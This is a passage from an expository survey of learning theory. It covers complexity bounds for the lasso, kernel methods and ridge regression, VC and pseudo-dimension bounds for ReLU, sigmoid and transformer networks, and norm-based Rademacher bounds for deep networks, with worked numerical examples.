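The lasso, a regression method that tends to set most weights to zero, limits the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |w_d|. Let this sum be at most B and let every input value lie between −1 and 1. The correlation with the coin flips is then largest when all the weight is on a single input, with a positive or negative sign, so only 2d functions matter. Massart's lemma for 2d functions gives

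Rad(F, S) ≤ B·√(2 ln(2d) / n)

For B = 1, d = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.054. With only 1,000 inputs it would be 0.039.

The logarithm is necessary in general. If d = 2ⁿ and each possible pattern of signs on the sample has its own input, every set of coin flips matches some input, and the complexity is B. Awasthi and colleagues also use an example with d = 2ⁿ, but call this unrealistic for most applications. They also tighten the bound by replacing the largest input value with the largest root-mean-square value of any input over the sample. For example, if each input records whether a certain word occurs in a document, and no word occurs in more than 1% of the documents, the bound falls by a factor of at least ten.

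Their results also cover other limits on the weights. If the only limit is that no weight exceeds B in absolute value, the complexity for inputs of ±1 is at most B·d/√n. For B = 1, this bound is larger than √(d/n). The best choice of limit depends on the function the class has to contain. The next table compares two functions of a million inputs of ±1, with n = 10,000. For each type of limit, B is the smallest value for which the class contains the function.

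| Limit on | Class must contain one input with weight 1 | Class must contain the average of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute sum | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Length | 10 | 0.01 |
| Largest single weight | 10,000 | 0.01 |

An absolute-sum limit suits predictors that use few inputs, and a length limit suits those that spread their weight over many.

### Infinitely many dimensions

BR/√n does not depend on d, so d can be infinite. *Kernel methods* use this by applying a linear model, f(x) = w·φ(x), to a long or infinite list of features φ(x) computed from the input x. Bartlett and colleagues count such models as linear because they are linear in their parameters, even when they are nonlinear in x.

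Nobody has to compute the features. The method needs only the inner products k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and the function k that gives them is called the kernel. Any part of w at right angles to all the vectors φ(xᵢ) in the training sample adds length without changing a single training output. The shortest w that achieves a given fit therefore has no such part, and the fitted function has the form

f(x) = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x)

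with one coefficient for each training example. For images with 256 pixels, the kernel (1 + x·x′)⁴ corresponds to all polynomials of degree up to 4, which have 186,043,585 coefficients. Computing it takes one inner product of 256 numbers, an addition and a fourth power.

The Gaussian kernel with one input variable, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), has infinitely many features, e^(−x²/2)·xʲ/√(j!) for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Multiplying each feature of x by the same feature of x′ and summing gives e^(−x²/2)·e^(−x′²/2) times the series for e^(xx′). This product equals the kernel. Northeastern University's course slides *Complexity of models* list the VC dimension of a support vector machine with this kernel as infinite. For any distinct inputs, the matrix of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is invertible, so we can choose coefficients that produce any outputs.

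Every input has k(x, x) = 1, though, so its feature vector has length 1. If w has length at most 10 and n = 10,000, the Rademacher complexity is again at most 0.1. When the inputs lie far apart, the kernel values between different inputs are close to zero, so fitting n random labels of ±1 takes a weight vector of length about √n. With B = √n and R = 1, the bound is 1, which is too large to give a guarantee for a model that fits noise.

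Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, obtain a related guarantee without assuming any probability distribution. Define the norm of a function as the length of its shortest weight vector. Let f₁ be the function of smallest norm that fits the training data exactly, and f₂ the one that fits both the training data and some new data exactly. Then

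average squared error of f₁ on the new data ≤ D²·(‖f₂‖² − ‖f₁‖²)

where D is the largest root-mean-square output on the new inputs for a function of norm 1 that is zero at every training input. The proof uses the difference f₂ − f₁, which is zero at the training inputs and equals the errors of f₁ at the new ones. It is also at right angles to f₁, so its squared norm is ‖f₂‖² − ‖f₁‖².

Suppose the feature vectors have length at most R, and we predict each label using the smallest-norm linear function that fits the earlier examples. Each squared error is then at most R² times the increase in the fit's squared norm when we add that example. If a function of norm B fits the whole sequence, the squared errors add up to at most B²R², regardless of the number of features. For BR = 10 and 10,000 examples, the average squared error is at most 0.01. This argument requires labels that a function of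 moderate norm can fit exactly, so noisy labels weaken it by increasing B.

### A finite dimension at each margin

A kernel class can have infinite pseudo-dimension, but its fat-shattering dimension at any margin γ is at most (BR/γ)² when its weight vectors have length at most B and its feature vectors have length at most R.

Suppose the class fat-shatters m points at margin γ. As in Høgsgaard's proof for votes, the thresholds cancel when we average over the random signs, so the Rademacher complexity on these points is at least γ. It is also at most BR/√m, so m ≤ (BR/γ)².

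This limit is exact up to rounding if there are enough dimensions. Suppose m inputs of length R are at right angles to each other, and w has a component of γ/R or −γ/R along each. Choosing the signs of these components gives every possible pattern of outputs γ and −γ. The length of w is γ√m/R, which is at most B when m ≤ (BR/γ)². If w has d components, the dimension at margin γ is therefore the smaller of d and (BR/γ)², rounded down. For d = 1,000,000 and BR = 10, it is 100 at a margin of 1, 10,000 at a margin of 0.1, and equal to the parameter count at a margin of 0.01.

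In its simplest form, a support vector machine picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, which keeps BR/γ as small as the data allow. The margin bound then applies with a complexity term that contains no d, although the version with a fixed margin requires choosing B and γ before seeing the data.

(BR/γ)² also appears in an older result about the perceptron, an algorithm that goes through the examples in turn and corrects its weights after each mistake. If the inputs have length at most 1 and some weight vector of length 1 classifies them all with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes. Vempala (2021), in *VC Dimension*, describes a different method whose limit on mistakes grows only with log(1/γ) but also grows with the number of weights, d. It keeps all weight vectors of length at most 1 that classify the examples so far correctly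 and predicts by majority vote, so each mistake eliminates at least half of their volume. The vectors that classify every example correctly may fill only a fraction (γ/2)^d of the original volume, so the limit is d·log₂(2/γ) mistakes. At γ = 0.1, this is 43 for ten weights and 4.3 million for a million weights, while the perceptron's limit is 100 in both cases.

### Fractional parameters in ridge regression

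Ridge regression keeps all d weights whatever its penalty α on their squared length, but a large penalty restricts them. The effective degrees of freedom measure how many parameters the method effectively uses, which need not be a whole number.

To compute it, rotate the inputs to uncorrelated directions and let sⱼ² be the sum of the squared sample values along direction j. Ordinary least squares fits a coefficient in each direction. Ridge regression multiplies this coefficient by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + α), which is close to 1 if the data vary a lot in that direction and close to 0 if they hardly vary. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these factors:

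df = Σ sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + α)

For three inputs with s² = 100, 10 and 1, this gives the following values.

| Penalty α | Factor for s² = 100 | Factor for s² = 10 | Factor for s² = 1 | df |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The Northeastern University slides derive this count from a definition that applies to any fitting method. If the labels contain independent noise with variance V, the degrees of freedom are

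df = (1/V) · Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value for the training label yᵢ, and the inputs stay fixed. Predicting the mean label everywhere has one degree of freedom, and returning each training label unchanged has n. Averaging the labels of the k nearest neighbours, counting the point itself, has n/k, although this method has no weights to count.

Under this definition, df determines the expected gap for the squared loss exactly. The training label yᵢ and a fresh label drawn at the same input have the same mean and variance, but only the training label influenced ŷᵢ, so the expected squared error on the fresh label is larger by 2·Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ). Averaged over the sample, the gap is 2V·df/n. With V = 1 and n = 100, that is 0.06 for least squares on three inputs and 0.03 for ridge regression with α = 10. For ordinary regression, this is the same penalty as in AIC.

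The exact formula covers only one fitting method on fixed inputs, whereas the complexity measures bound the gap for every function in a class. According to the slides, using d as the count also requires a basis fixed in advance. If a method uses the labels to decide where a piecewise curve should bend, its degrees of freedom can exceed the number of coefficients.

The effective degrees of freedom also connect the two Rademacher bounds for linear functions. Consider all weight vectors that satisfy

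(1/n) · (Σ f(xᵢ)² + α|w|²) ≤ 1

This limits the outputs on the sample and the length of the weights together. Maximising the correlation with the coin flips under this constraint and averaging as before gives a complexity of at most √(df/n). At α = 0, only the mean square of the outputs matters. If the inputs are independent, df then equals d and the bound is √(d/n). For very large α, only the length of the weights matters, with B = √(n/α), and df is close to the sum of the squared input lengths divided by α. If every input has length R, the bound is then close to BR/√n. In the three-input example with n = 100, the bound √(df/n) falls from 0.17 at α = 0 to 0.12 at α = 10 and 0.08 at α = 100.

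## How large are the VC and pseudo-dimension of neural networks and other nonlinear models?

In a linear model, each independent weight adds exactly one to the VC dimension and the pseudo-dimension. This rule doesn't hold for nonlinear models. For example, the family sign(sin(ωx)) has infinite VC dimension with a single parameter. The dimension is finite for models that compute their outputs with a limited number of additions, multiplications and comparisons. *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) gives a general way to bound the dimension of such models.

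### Counting regions in parameter space

Suppose that a classifier has p parameters, and that its label for an input depends on S tests. Each test asks whether some polynomial in the input and the parameters is positive, negative or zero, and the polynomials have degree at most q. The label can be any logical combination of the answers. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension is then at most

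2p · log₂(8eqS)

Like the proof for hyperparameter tuning, this proof counts regions in parameter space. For m fixed inputs, the tests become mS polynomials in the parameters alone. The zeros of these polynomials separate regions in which the labels do not change, so the number of regions and boundaries limits the number of labellings.

With one parameter, the regions are intervals on a line. For ten inputs and one test of degree 2, there are ten polynomials with at most two zeros each, and these 20 zeros cut the line into at most 21 intervals. Even if every zero gives a labelling of its own, the classifier can produce only 41 labellings of the ten inputs, far fewer than 1,024. For p parameters, a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968 leads to a limit of (8eqmS/p)^p. Shattering m inputs takes 2^m labellings, so

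m ≤ p·log₂(8eqS) + p·log₂(m/p)

If m/p is at most 8eqS, the second term is no larger than the first, and the bound follows. The ratio m/p cannot exceed 8eqS. If it did, m would be less than 2p·log₂(m/p), which is possible only when m/p is below 4, but 8eqS is always above 21.

The class of unions of ten disks in the plane has 30 parameters (two centre coordinates and a radius for each disk). A point belongs to a union if it satisfies at least one of ten polynomial inequalities of degree 2, so the VC dimension is at most 525. The VC dimension is also at least 30, because each disk can pick out any subset of three points in its own part of the plane.

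The same argument applies to algorithms. Suppose an algorithm computes each label using t additions, multiplications and comparisons. Each comparison splits the computation into at most two branches, so there are fewer than 2^t different tests. Each multiplication at most doubles the degree, so q is at most 2^t. The bound depends on the logarithms of these two numbers, which are at most t, so the VC dimension is at most 4pt + 9p. A neural network with W weights performs about two operations per weight, so the bound is of order W² for networks with piecewise polynomial activation functions.

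According to Goldberg and Jerrum, the conditions exclude little that anyone would want to learn with. The exceptions are functions such as the sine and rounding down, and artificial encodings that pack several numbers into one by interleaving their decimals. *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) gives a geometric exception, using an earlier construction of convex bodies in three-dimensional space. Shifting such a body without rotating it takes only three parameters, but the shifted copies can shatter sets of any size. The body's surface is too irregular to describe with a few polynomials.

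When the parameters must satisfy polynomial equations, the parameter count p can overstate how many of them can vary independently. *Erzeugunsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with rational activation function* (2025) replaces p with the dimension of the set of allowed parameter values, again up to logarithmic factors.

### From labels to numerical outputs

As with linear models, we can extend a VC dimension bound to the pseudo-dimension by treating the threshold t as an extra input. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) does this for a class of networks. The extra input adds no parameters, so the bound 2p·log₂(8eqS) also applies to the pseudo-dimension.

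For a neural network, we can connect t directly to the output with one extra weight. Setting that weight to −1 turns the output f(x) into f(x) − t, so the pseudo-dimension of the original network is at most the VC dimension of the enlarged one. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues state that the two dimensions are equal for a fixed architecture (a fixed arrangement of units and connections). This is slightly too strong, although their bounds hold for both.

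The pseudo-dimension can exceed the VC dimension even for a small network. The functions a·max(0, wx + b) + c of one input x are monotone, so their sign changes at most once and the VC dimension is 2. But the class pseudo-shatters the points 1, 2 and 3 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2. The function 2.5·max(0, x − 2) + 0.5 has outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 3, which are above, below and above the thresholds. The function 1.5 − 2.5·max(0, 2 − x) has outputs −1, 1.5 and 1.5, which are below, above and below. Straight lines produce the other six patterns, so the pseudo-dimension is at least 3.

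### Building the upper bound layer by layer

A network has W parameters, L layers and U units. Each unit computes z, the sum of its weighted inputs and a constant, and then applies an activation function to z. The last unit applies no activation function, and the sign of its output is the label.

The simplest activation function is a step, which outputs one value when z is positive and another when it is not. A step unit with v parameters is a linear classifier of VC dimension v, so it can label m inputs in at most (em/v)^v ways. Once the first layer's outputs are fixed, the second layer also has m fixed inputs, so the same limit applies to each of its units. Zhao multiplies these limits over the whole network and gets at most (em)^W, which is smaller than 2^m once m exceeds some constant times W log W. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order W log W, regardless of the number of layers.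 In 1994, Wolfgang Maass constructed step networks that reach this order, so it is the best possible.

Most networks today use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs, or a smooth relative of it. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues bound the dimension of ReLU networks by dividing the parameter space one layer at a time. In the first layer, each unit's sum at each input is a linear function of the weights. The zeros of these functions divide the parameter space into regions where each unit stays either on or off at each of the m inputs. Each unit's output there is either 0 or z, so the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree at most 2 in the weights. Their zeros divide each region into smaller ones.

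In layer i, the sums have degree at most i and depend on all the parameters up to that layer. If there are Wᵢ such parameters and kᵢ units in the layer, this layer multiplies the number of regions by at most

2 · (2emikᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ

Multiplying over all layers adds the exponents, for a total of W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L. This total is at most LW, and the VC dimension is at most of order WL log W. Depth matters because a first-layer weight still influences the polynomials in every later layer. In a step network, each layer's outputs are constant within a region, so a first-layer weight has no such influence there and the exponents add up to only W.

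The sum of the exponents also depends on where the parameters are. With ten layers of equal size, it is 5.5W. It is close to 10W if almost all the parameters are in the first layer, and close to W if almost all are in the last. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that parameters near the input raise the dimension more.

With an activation function such as max(0, z)², the degree roughly doubles with every layer, so its logarithm grows in proportion to the depth. The upper bound then becomes WL² + WL log W. Bartlett and colleagues also apply the Goldberg–Jerrum theorem directly, by listing every combination of on and off units. The number of tests is exponential in U, so this gives a second bound of order WU.

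### Sigmoid units

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) contains an exponential, so Warren's count does not apply to it. In 1993, Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag used model theory to prove that sigmoid networks have finite VC dimension. Networks with other activation functions that are just as smooth and always increasing can have infinite VC dimension.

Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, found the first polynomial bound on the VC dimension of sigmoidal networks, of order (WU)² for W parameters and U units. They followed Goldberg and Jerrum but replaced polynomials with equations that also contain exponentials. For k exponentials, a theorem of Askold Khovanskii limits the solution set to about 2^(k²/2) separate pieces, times smaller factors. The proof considers up to W inputs together, and each input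 adds one exponential per unit, so k is about WU. Taking the logarithm of Khovanskii's limit then gives the order (WU)². A network can have nearly as many units as parameters, so in terms of W alone the bound is of order W⁴.

The following table compares the bounds. The last column applies the upper bounds, including their constants, to a network with 100 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 units each and a single output. This network has 91,001 parameters and 901 units.

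| Activation | Upper bound (order) | Largest known dimension (order) | Upper bound for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | W log W | W log W | 1.5 million |
| ReLU | WL log W | WL log(W/L) | 10.6 million |
| max(0, z)² | WL² + WL log W, or WU | WL log(W/L) | 14.3 million |
| Sigmoid | (WU)² | WL log(W/L) | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ |

If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the network can represent at most 2^(32W) functions, so its VC dimension is at most 32W, or 2.9 million. This is smaller than every bound in the last column except the one for steps, and about two billion times smaller than the one for sigmoids. Goldberg and Jerrum consider such a count unhelpful because it depends only on the number format and the number of parameters.

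### How 4,202 parameters shatter 100,000 points

The lower bound for ReLU networks comes from a construction called bit extraction, which stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. The sine family also stores labels in digits, but a ReLU network needs additional layers to read them.

Suppose the network stores 1,000 numbers with 100 binary digits each. An input consists of two lists, each all zeros except for a single 1. The 1 in the first list, which has 1,000 entries, selects a stored number, and the 1 in the second, which has 100 entries, selects one of that number's digits. There are 100,000 such inputs, and the network has to give them any labels we choose, written here as 0 and 1. We therefore set each digit to the label of the input that selects it.

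The first layer's weights are the stored numbers, so its output is the selected number. A series of blocks then extracts the binary digits from left to right. In each block, the next digit is 1 if the number is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The block then doubles the number and subtracts the digit. The steps for 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, are as follows.

| Number | At least 1/2? | Digit | Passed on |
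|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6875 | yes | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | no | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | yes | 1 | 0 |

A ReLU network's output can't jump from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2, but it can rise steeply just below 1/2. This is enough, because a number below 1/2 with 100 binary digits is at least 2^(−100) below it. Finally, the network computes max(0, s + b − 1) for each position, where b is the digit and s is the entry of the second list. The result is 1 if the position is selected and its digit is 1, and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all positions is the label.

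Selecting the number takes 1,001 parameters, the 100 blocks take 28 each, and the last step takes 401. The network has 4,202 parameters, 1,302 units and 503 layers in total, and it shatters at least 100,000 points, or almost 24 per parameter. Each additional stored number adds one parameter and 100 points, because all stored numbers share the same blocks.

Bartlett and colleagues improved on earlier versions of this construction by reading several digits in each block. Reading two at a time reduces the network to 253 layers and raises the number of parameters only to 4,302. With the best block size, the dimension reaches order WL log(W/L), which matches the upper bound to within a constant factor for any realistic depth. A gap remains only if the number of layers is almost as large as the number of parameters, and it is at most logarithmic.

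Bit extraction cannot give a better lower bound, because a network can extract only a limited number of digits. The last binary digit of successive integers alternates between 0 and 1. To compute this digit for every integer from 0 to 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, the output has to cross 1/2 at least 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 times. As a function of one input, a ReLU network is piecewise linear with at most (cW/L)^L pieces for some constant c, so it can extract at most order L log(W/L) digits.

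These lower bounds hold for some networks with W parameters and L layers, but others of the same size can have a much smaller dimension. For example, a ReLU network with 1,100 inputs and 503 layers of one unit each has 2,105 parameters and a VC dimension of 1,101. Each layer after the first applies a monotone function to a single number, so the network can produce the same labellings as a linear classifier. The construction used to prove the lower bounds also needs weights with 100 binary digits, which 32-bit numbers cannot hold.

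Bit extraction also works with step units if the network has other units that pass on their input unchanged. A sigmoid unit can imitate a step unit when its incoming weights are very large, and it can pass on its input when they are very small because it is then almost linear. Deep sigmoid networks therefore also reach order WL log(W/L), which is W² when the depth is proportional to W. The upper bound in that case is W⁴. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) notes that the bounds for such activation functions still do not match. Restricting the inputs can remove the gap. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites a bound of order W for two-layer sigmoid networks with integer inputs from a fixed range.

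### Limits on approximation

The upper bounds on VC dimension also limit how well networks can approximate other functions. Consider all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope stays between −1 and 1, and choose N points spaced 1/N apart. At each point, the function can be either 1/(2N) or −1/(2N), since straight lines between these values have a slope of at most 1 in either direction. A network that is always within less than 1/(2N) of such a function has the same sign as the function at all N points. If the network could approximate every function in the class this closely, it would shatter the N points, so N could be at most its VC dimension D. For N = D + 1, some function in the class must therefore differ from every function the network can represent by at least 1/(2(D + 1)) somewhere.

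The largest error is thus at least of order 1/(W log W) for step networks and 1/(WL log W) for ReLU networks. With more than one input, the points form a grid, and the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses such a grid with the older bounds W² and L²W ln(2W) for activation functions of the form max(0, z)^k.

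This argument does not bound the average error, which can be small even if the network is wrong at every grid point. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, bounded the average error from below using the fat-shattering dimension, which they bounded in turn by the pseudo-dimension. For smooth functions and ReLU networks, they found that the average error cannot shrink faster than the largest error, apart from logarithmic factors. For non-decreasing functions of several variables, the rate depends on how strongly the average weights large errors.

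### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which process a sequence of T tokens, usually words or parts of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position an average of information from other positions, weighted by a score computed for each of them. The number of parameters normally does not depend on T, but the VC dimension can.

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies *hard attention*, in which a position uses only the positions with the highest score. It shows that a transformer with W parameters, L layers and ReLU units has a VC dimension of at most order WL log(TW) on sequences of length T, and that some transformers reach order WL log(TW/L). The proof of the upper bound again counts regions in parameter space. The highest scores can be found by comparing all pairs of positions for each position, which takes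 about T³ polynomial tests per sequence for each attention mechanism. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which is 3 log T, so it grows slowly with the sequence length.

The lower-bound construction extends bit extraction by storing a table of possible labellings in the input. With T = 1,025, the first 1,024 positions can hold all 1,024 ways to label ten points. The parameters store the address of the right labelling and attention looks it up, so one address sets ten labels. A network with L layers can unpack L addresses from the same parameter and look up one per layer. For an address to set 20 labels, the sequence would need more than a million positions.

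Yang and colleagues also consider models that write T′ intermediate tokens before their answer. If the training data include these tokens, the number of examples needed for a given error is of order WL log((T + T′)W), up to factors that depend on the error and the confidence. Choosing a model that reproduces every intermediate token in the training data is enough to reach the given error with this many examples, and no other way of using the data can do so with substantially fewer.

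In practice, transformers use *softmax attention*, which gives every position a positive weight proportional to the exponential of its score. These exponentials cause the same problem as in sigmoid networks. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends Karpinski and Macintyre's method to this case and obtains an upper bound of order T⁴ for a fixed architecture. Attention needs one exponential for each pair of positions, so the number of exponentials is of order T², and applying Khovanskii's theorem squares that number.

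Their lower bound is of order T. The proof uses binary sequences and a transformer whose output depends only on the number of ones. The label for each possible number of ones is stored in the positional encoding, a list of vectors that marks each token's position. Only this encoding changes between labellings, while the learned weights stay the same. The linear lower bound is therefore hard to compare with the logarithmic upper bound for hard attention, where Yang and colleagues keep the positional encoding fixed. An encoding with a separate adjustable entry for each position also adds parameters as T grows.

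With a fixed positional encoding, the logarithmic lower bound still holds for softmax attention, because very large scores make it behave almost exactly like hard attention, which is enough for the table lookup. The known lower and upper bounds for this case are therefore much further apart, at log T and T⁴.

The upper bound shows that some tasks are impossible for transformers of fixed size. One example involves functions that depend only on how often each symbol occurs in a sequence of length T. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts grows like T⁵. Because these functions can label the combinations in any way, the VC dimension of the class also grows like T⁵, which is faster than that of any fixed-size transformer. For long enough sequences, such a transformer therefore cannot compute some of these functions, whatever its weights. A related argument shows that a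 transformer cannot read a digit of an input number if the digit's position grows faster than T⁴, even with exact arithmetic.

Dooley and colleagues leave open how fast the VC dimension of softmax transformers grows with T. They point out that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, have a similar gap between their upper and lower bounds. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag posed the recurrent-network problem in 1998, and Dooley and colleagues know of no solution.

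## How does limiting the size of the weights change the answer for networks?

The VC dimension of a ReLU network depends on the number and arrangement of its weights, but not on their size. Rademacher complexity also depends on their size, so, as in linear models, limiting how large the weights can be can keep Rademacher complexity small no matter how many there are.

For networks with one hidden layer, results about linear models give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. Suppose each hidden unit computes s(w·x), where s is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1 with slope at most 1 and s(−z) = −s(z). Let the absolute weights into each hidden unit add up to at most B, and those from the hidden units to the output to at most 1. The output is then a weighted average of hidden units and their negatives, so by convex-hull invariance the class of networks has the same complexity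 as the class of single units. The contraction lemma removes s, which leaves a linear model with a limited absolute sum of weights. Bartlett and colleagues therefore obtain the same bound as for the lasso, B·√(2 ln(2d) / n) for d inputs between −1 and 1.

### Two ways to measure a weight matrix

For deeper networks, researchers usually limit a norm of each weight matrix. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal for matrices of rank 1, in which all rows are multiples of one row. A rotation of 100-dimensional space preserves all lengths, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10 because its matrix has 100 rows of length 1.

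The following argument is for a ReLU network with L weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, one output and no constant terms. The Frobenius norm of Aⱼ is at most Bⱼ, and every input has length at most R.

### Peeling off the layers

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks with limited weight norms by removing one layer at a time, starting from the output.

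Let h(x) be the list of outputs of the last hidden layer. The network computes f(x) = A_L·h(x), where A_L is a single row of weights. For fixed random signs σᵢ, the sum Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) is largest when A_L points in the direction of Σ σᵢh(xᵢ), as in the linear case, and it then equals B_L·|Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)|.

The j-th unit of the last hidden layer computes max(0, aⱼ·g(x)), where g(x) is the list of outputs one layer further down and aⱼ is a row of weights. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore take out the length of aⱼ, which leaves a vector uⱼ of length 1:

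|Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)|² = Σⱼ |aⱼ|² · ( Σᵢ σᵢ max(0, uⱼ·g(xᵢ)) )²

The squared lengths |aⱼ|² add up to at most B²_(L−1), so the total is largest when the unit with the largest squared sum has all the weight. The width of the layer does not appear in the result because extra units cannot increase this maximum.

This leaves B_(L−1) times the largest value of |Σ σᵢ max(0, u·g(xᵢ))|. The contraction lemma removes the ReLU, at the cost of a factor of 2. The best u then points in the direction of Σ σᵢg(xᵢ), so the result is |Σ σᵢg(xᵢ)|, the original expression one layer further down. Repeating the step down to the inputs leaves |Σ σᵢxᵢ|, which averages at most R√n, so

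Rad(F, S) ≤ 2^(L−1) · B₁B₂…B_L · R/√n

The factor of 2 comes from the absolute value. The largest |S| among a set of sums S is at most the largest S plus the largest −S, since neither maximum is negative when all weights can be zero. Both maxima have the same average, because reversing every coin flip swaps them. The contraction lemma without absolute values bounds each average with no extra factor, and adding the two bounds gives the 2.

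The factor disappears with an activation function such as s above, because reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights reverses the sign of its output, so the absolute value makes no difference. Neyshabur and colleagues use this symmetry, which the ReLU lacks, for networks that limit the sum of the absolute values of the weights into each unit.

### From 2^L to √L

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the factor of 2 but moved it inside a logarithm, with the same device that proves Massart's lemma. If S is now the largest sum for given signs, then for any λ > 0 its average is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of exp(λS). Peeling a layer inside the exponential moves Bⱼ into the exponent and doubles the average of the exponential, not S itself. Writing B for the product B₁B₂…B_L, we get

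average of S ≤ (1/λ) · ln( 2^L · average of exp(λB·|Σ σᵢxᵢ|) )

The doublings now add L·ln(2)/λ instead of multiplying the bound by 2^L. The length |Σ σᵢxᵢ| averages at most R√n, and flipping one sign changes it by at most 2R, so it rarely rises far above its average. This limits the rest of the expression to BR√n + λB²R²n/2. Choosing the best λ and dividing by n gives

Rad(F, S) ≤ (1 + √(2L ln 2)) · B₁B₂…B_L · R/√n

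For ten layers, the depth factor falls from 512 to 4.7. For 100 layers, it falls from about 6 × 10²⁹ to 12.8.

### The product of the norms

The product B₁B₂…B_L can still grow exponentially with depth. The next table gives the improved bound for a million examples and inputs of length at most 1.

| Frobenius norm of each layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 0.0063 |
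| 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.27 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 6,570 |

Norms of 1 or 2 are small for wide layers. Consider a network with 100 inputs, nine hidden layers of 100 units and one output. If the first nine matrices are rotations and the last is a row of length 1, the output is never larger than the length of the input. But the product of the Frobenius norms is a billion, and the bound does not fall to 1 until there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples.

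Another bound, which Bartlett and colleagues include in their survey, suits such matrices better. Let tⱼ be the spectral norm of Aⱼ, and let sⱼ be the sum of the lengths of its rows. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

t₁t₂…t_L · ( Σ (sⱼ/tⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2) · R/√n

For the rotation network, the factor in front of R/√n is about 2,700, compared with 4.7 billion for the Frobenius bound. If each matrix has a single nonzero entry of 1, the Frobenius bound is better, with a factor of 4.7 instead of 32. The sums sⱼ can also measure each matrix's distance from a reference chosen before seeing the data, such as its random starting values.

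Limiting the spectral norms alone is not enough to remove the width. Golowich and colleagues proved that the complexity can then be of order √h times the product of the norms times R/√n, where h is the width. With Frobenius norms, the √h disappears from their lower bound, but the product remains. (For more than one layer, their construction needs activation functions that act on a whole layer at once, unlike the ReLU.)

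Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the sum of all squared weights. Limiting this sum also limits the product of the layers' norms, which is largest when all layers have the same norm. If the squared weights of ten layers add up to 40, the product is at most 1,024, when each layer has norm 2. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that under such a limit, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth.

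### What "size-independent" means

Golowich and colleagues also derived a bound that contains neither the width nor the depth. It requires a lower limit Γ on the product of the spectral norms. Up to logarithms of n, and for a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, it is of order

BR · √(ln(B/Γ)) / n^(1/4)

when B/Γ is at least e. Suppose that B/Γ is 100. The ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm is at least 1 in every layer, and these ratios multiply to at most 100. One of the first 1,000 layers must therefore have a ratio of at most 100^(1/1000), or about 1.005, which means that its matrix is almost of rank 1. Replacing it with a matrix of exactly rank 1 changes the network's outputs only slightly. All later layers together then compute a function of a single number, with limited slope. Such functions add little complexity, however many layers it takes to compute them.

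Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is tighter than the bound with √L only when L exceeds √n. With a million examples, that means more than 1,000 layers.

The bound is therefore "size-independent" only when B and Γ are held fixed, and making a real network larger usually changes its norms. To keep B at 10 with 100 layers of equal norm, each norm can be at most 1.023. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming fixed limits is quite restrictive in practice. However, the bound can be extended to norms measured after training by applying it to a series of limits, each twice the last, which makes it slightly looser.

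Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, often removes the √L without losing the 1/√n rate. Let q_k be the product of the spectral limits of the first k layers divided by the product of their Frobenius limits, with q₀ = 1. The bound is

Rad(F, S) ≤ 15 · √(q₀ + q₁ + … + q_(L−1)) · BR/√n

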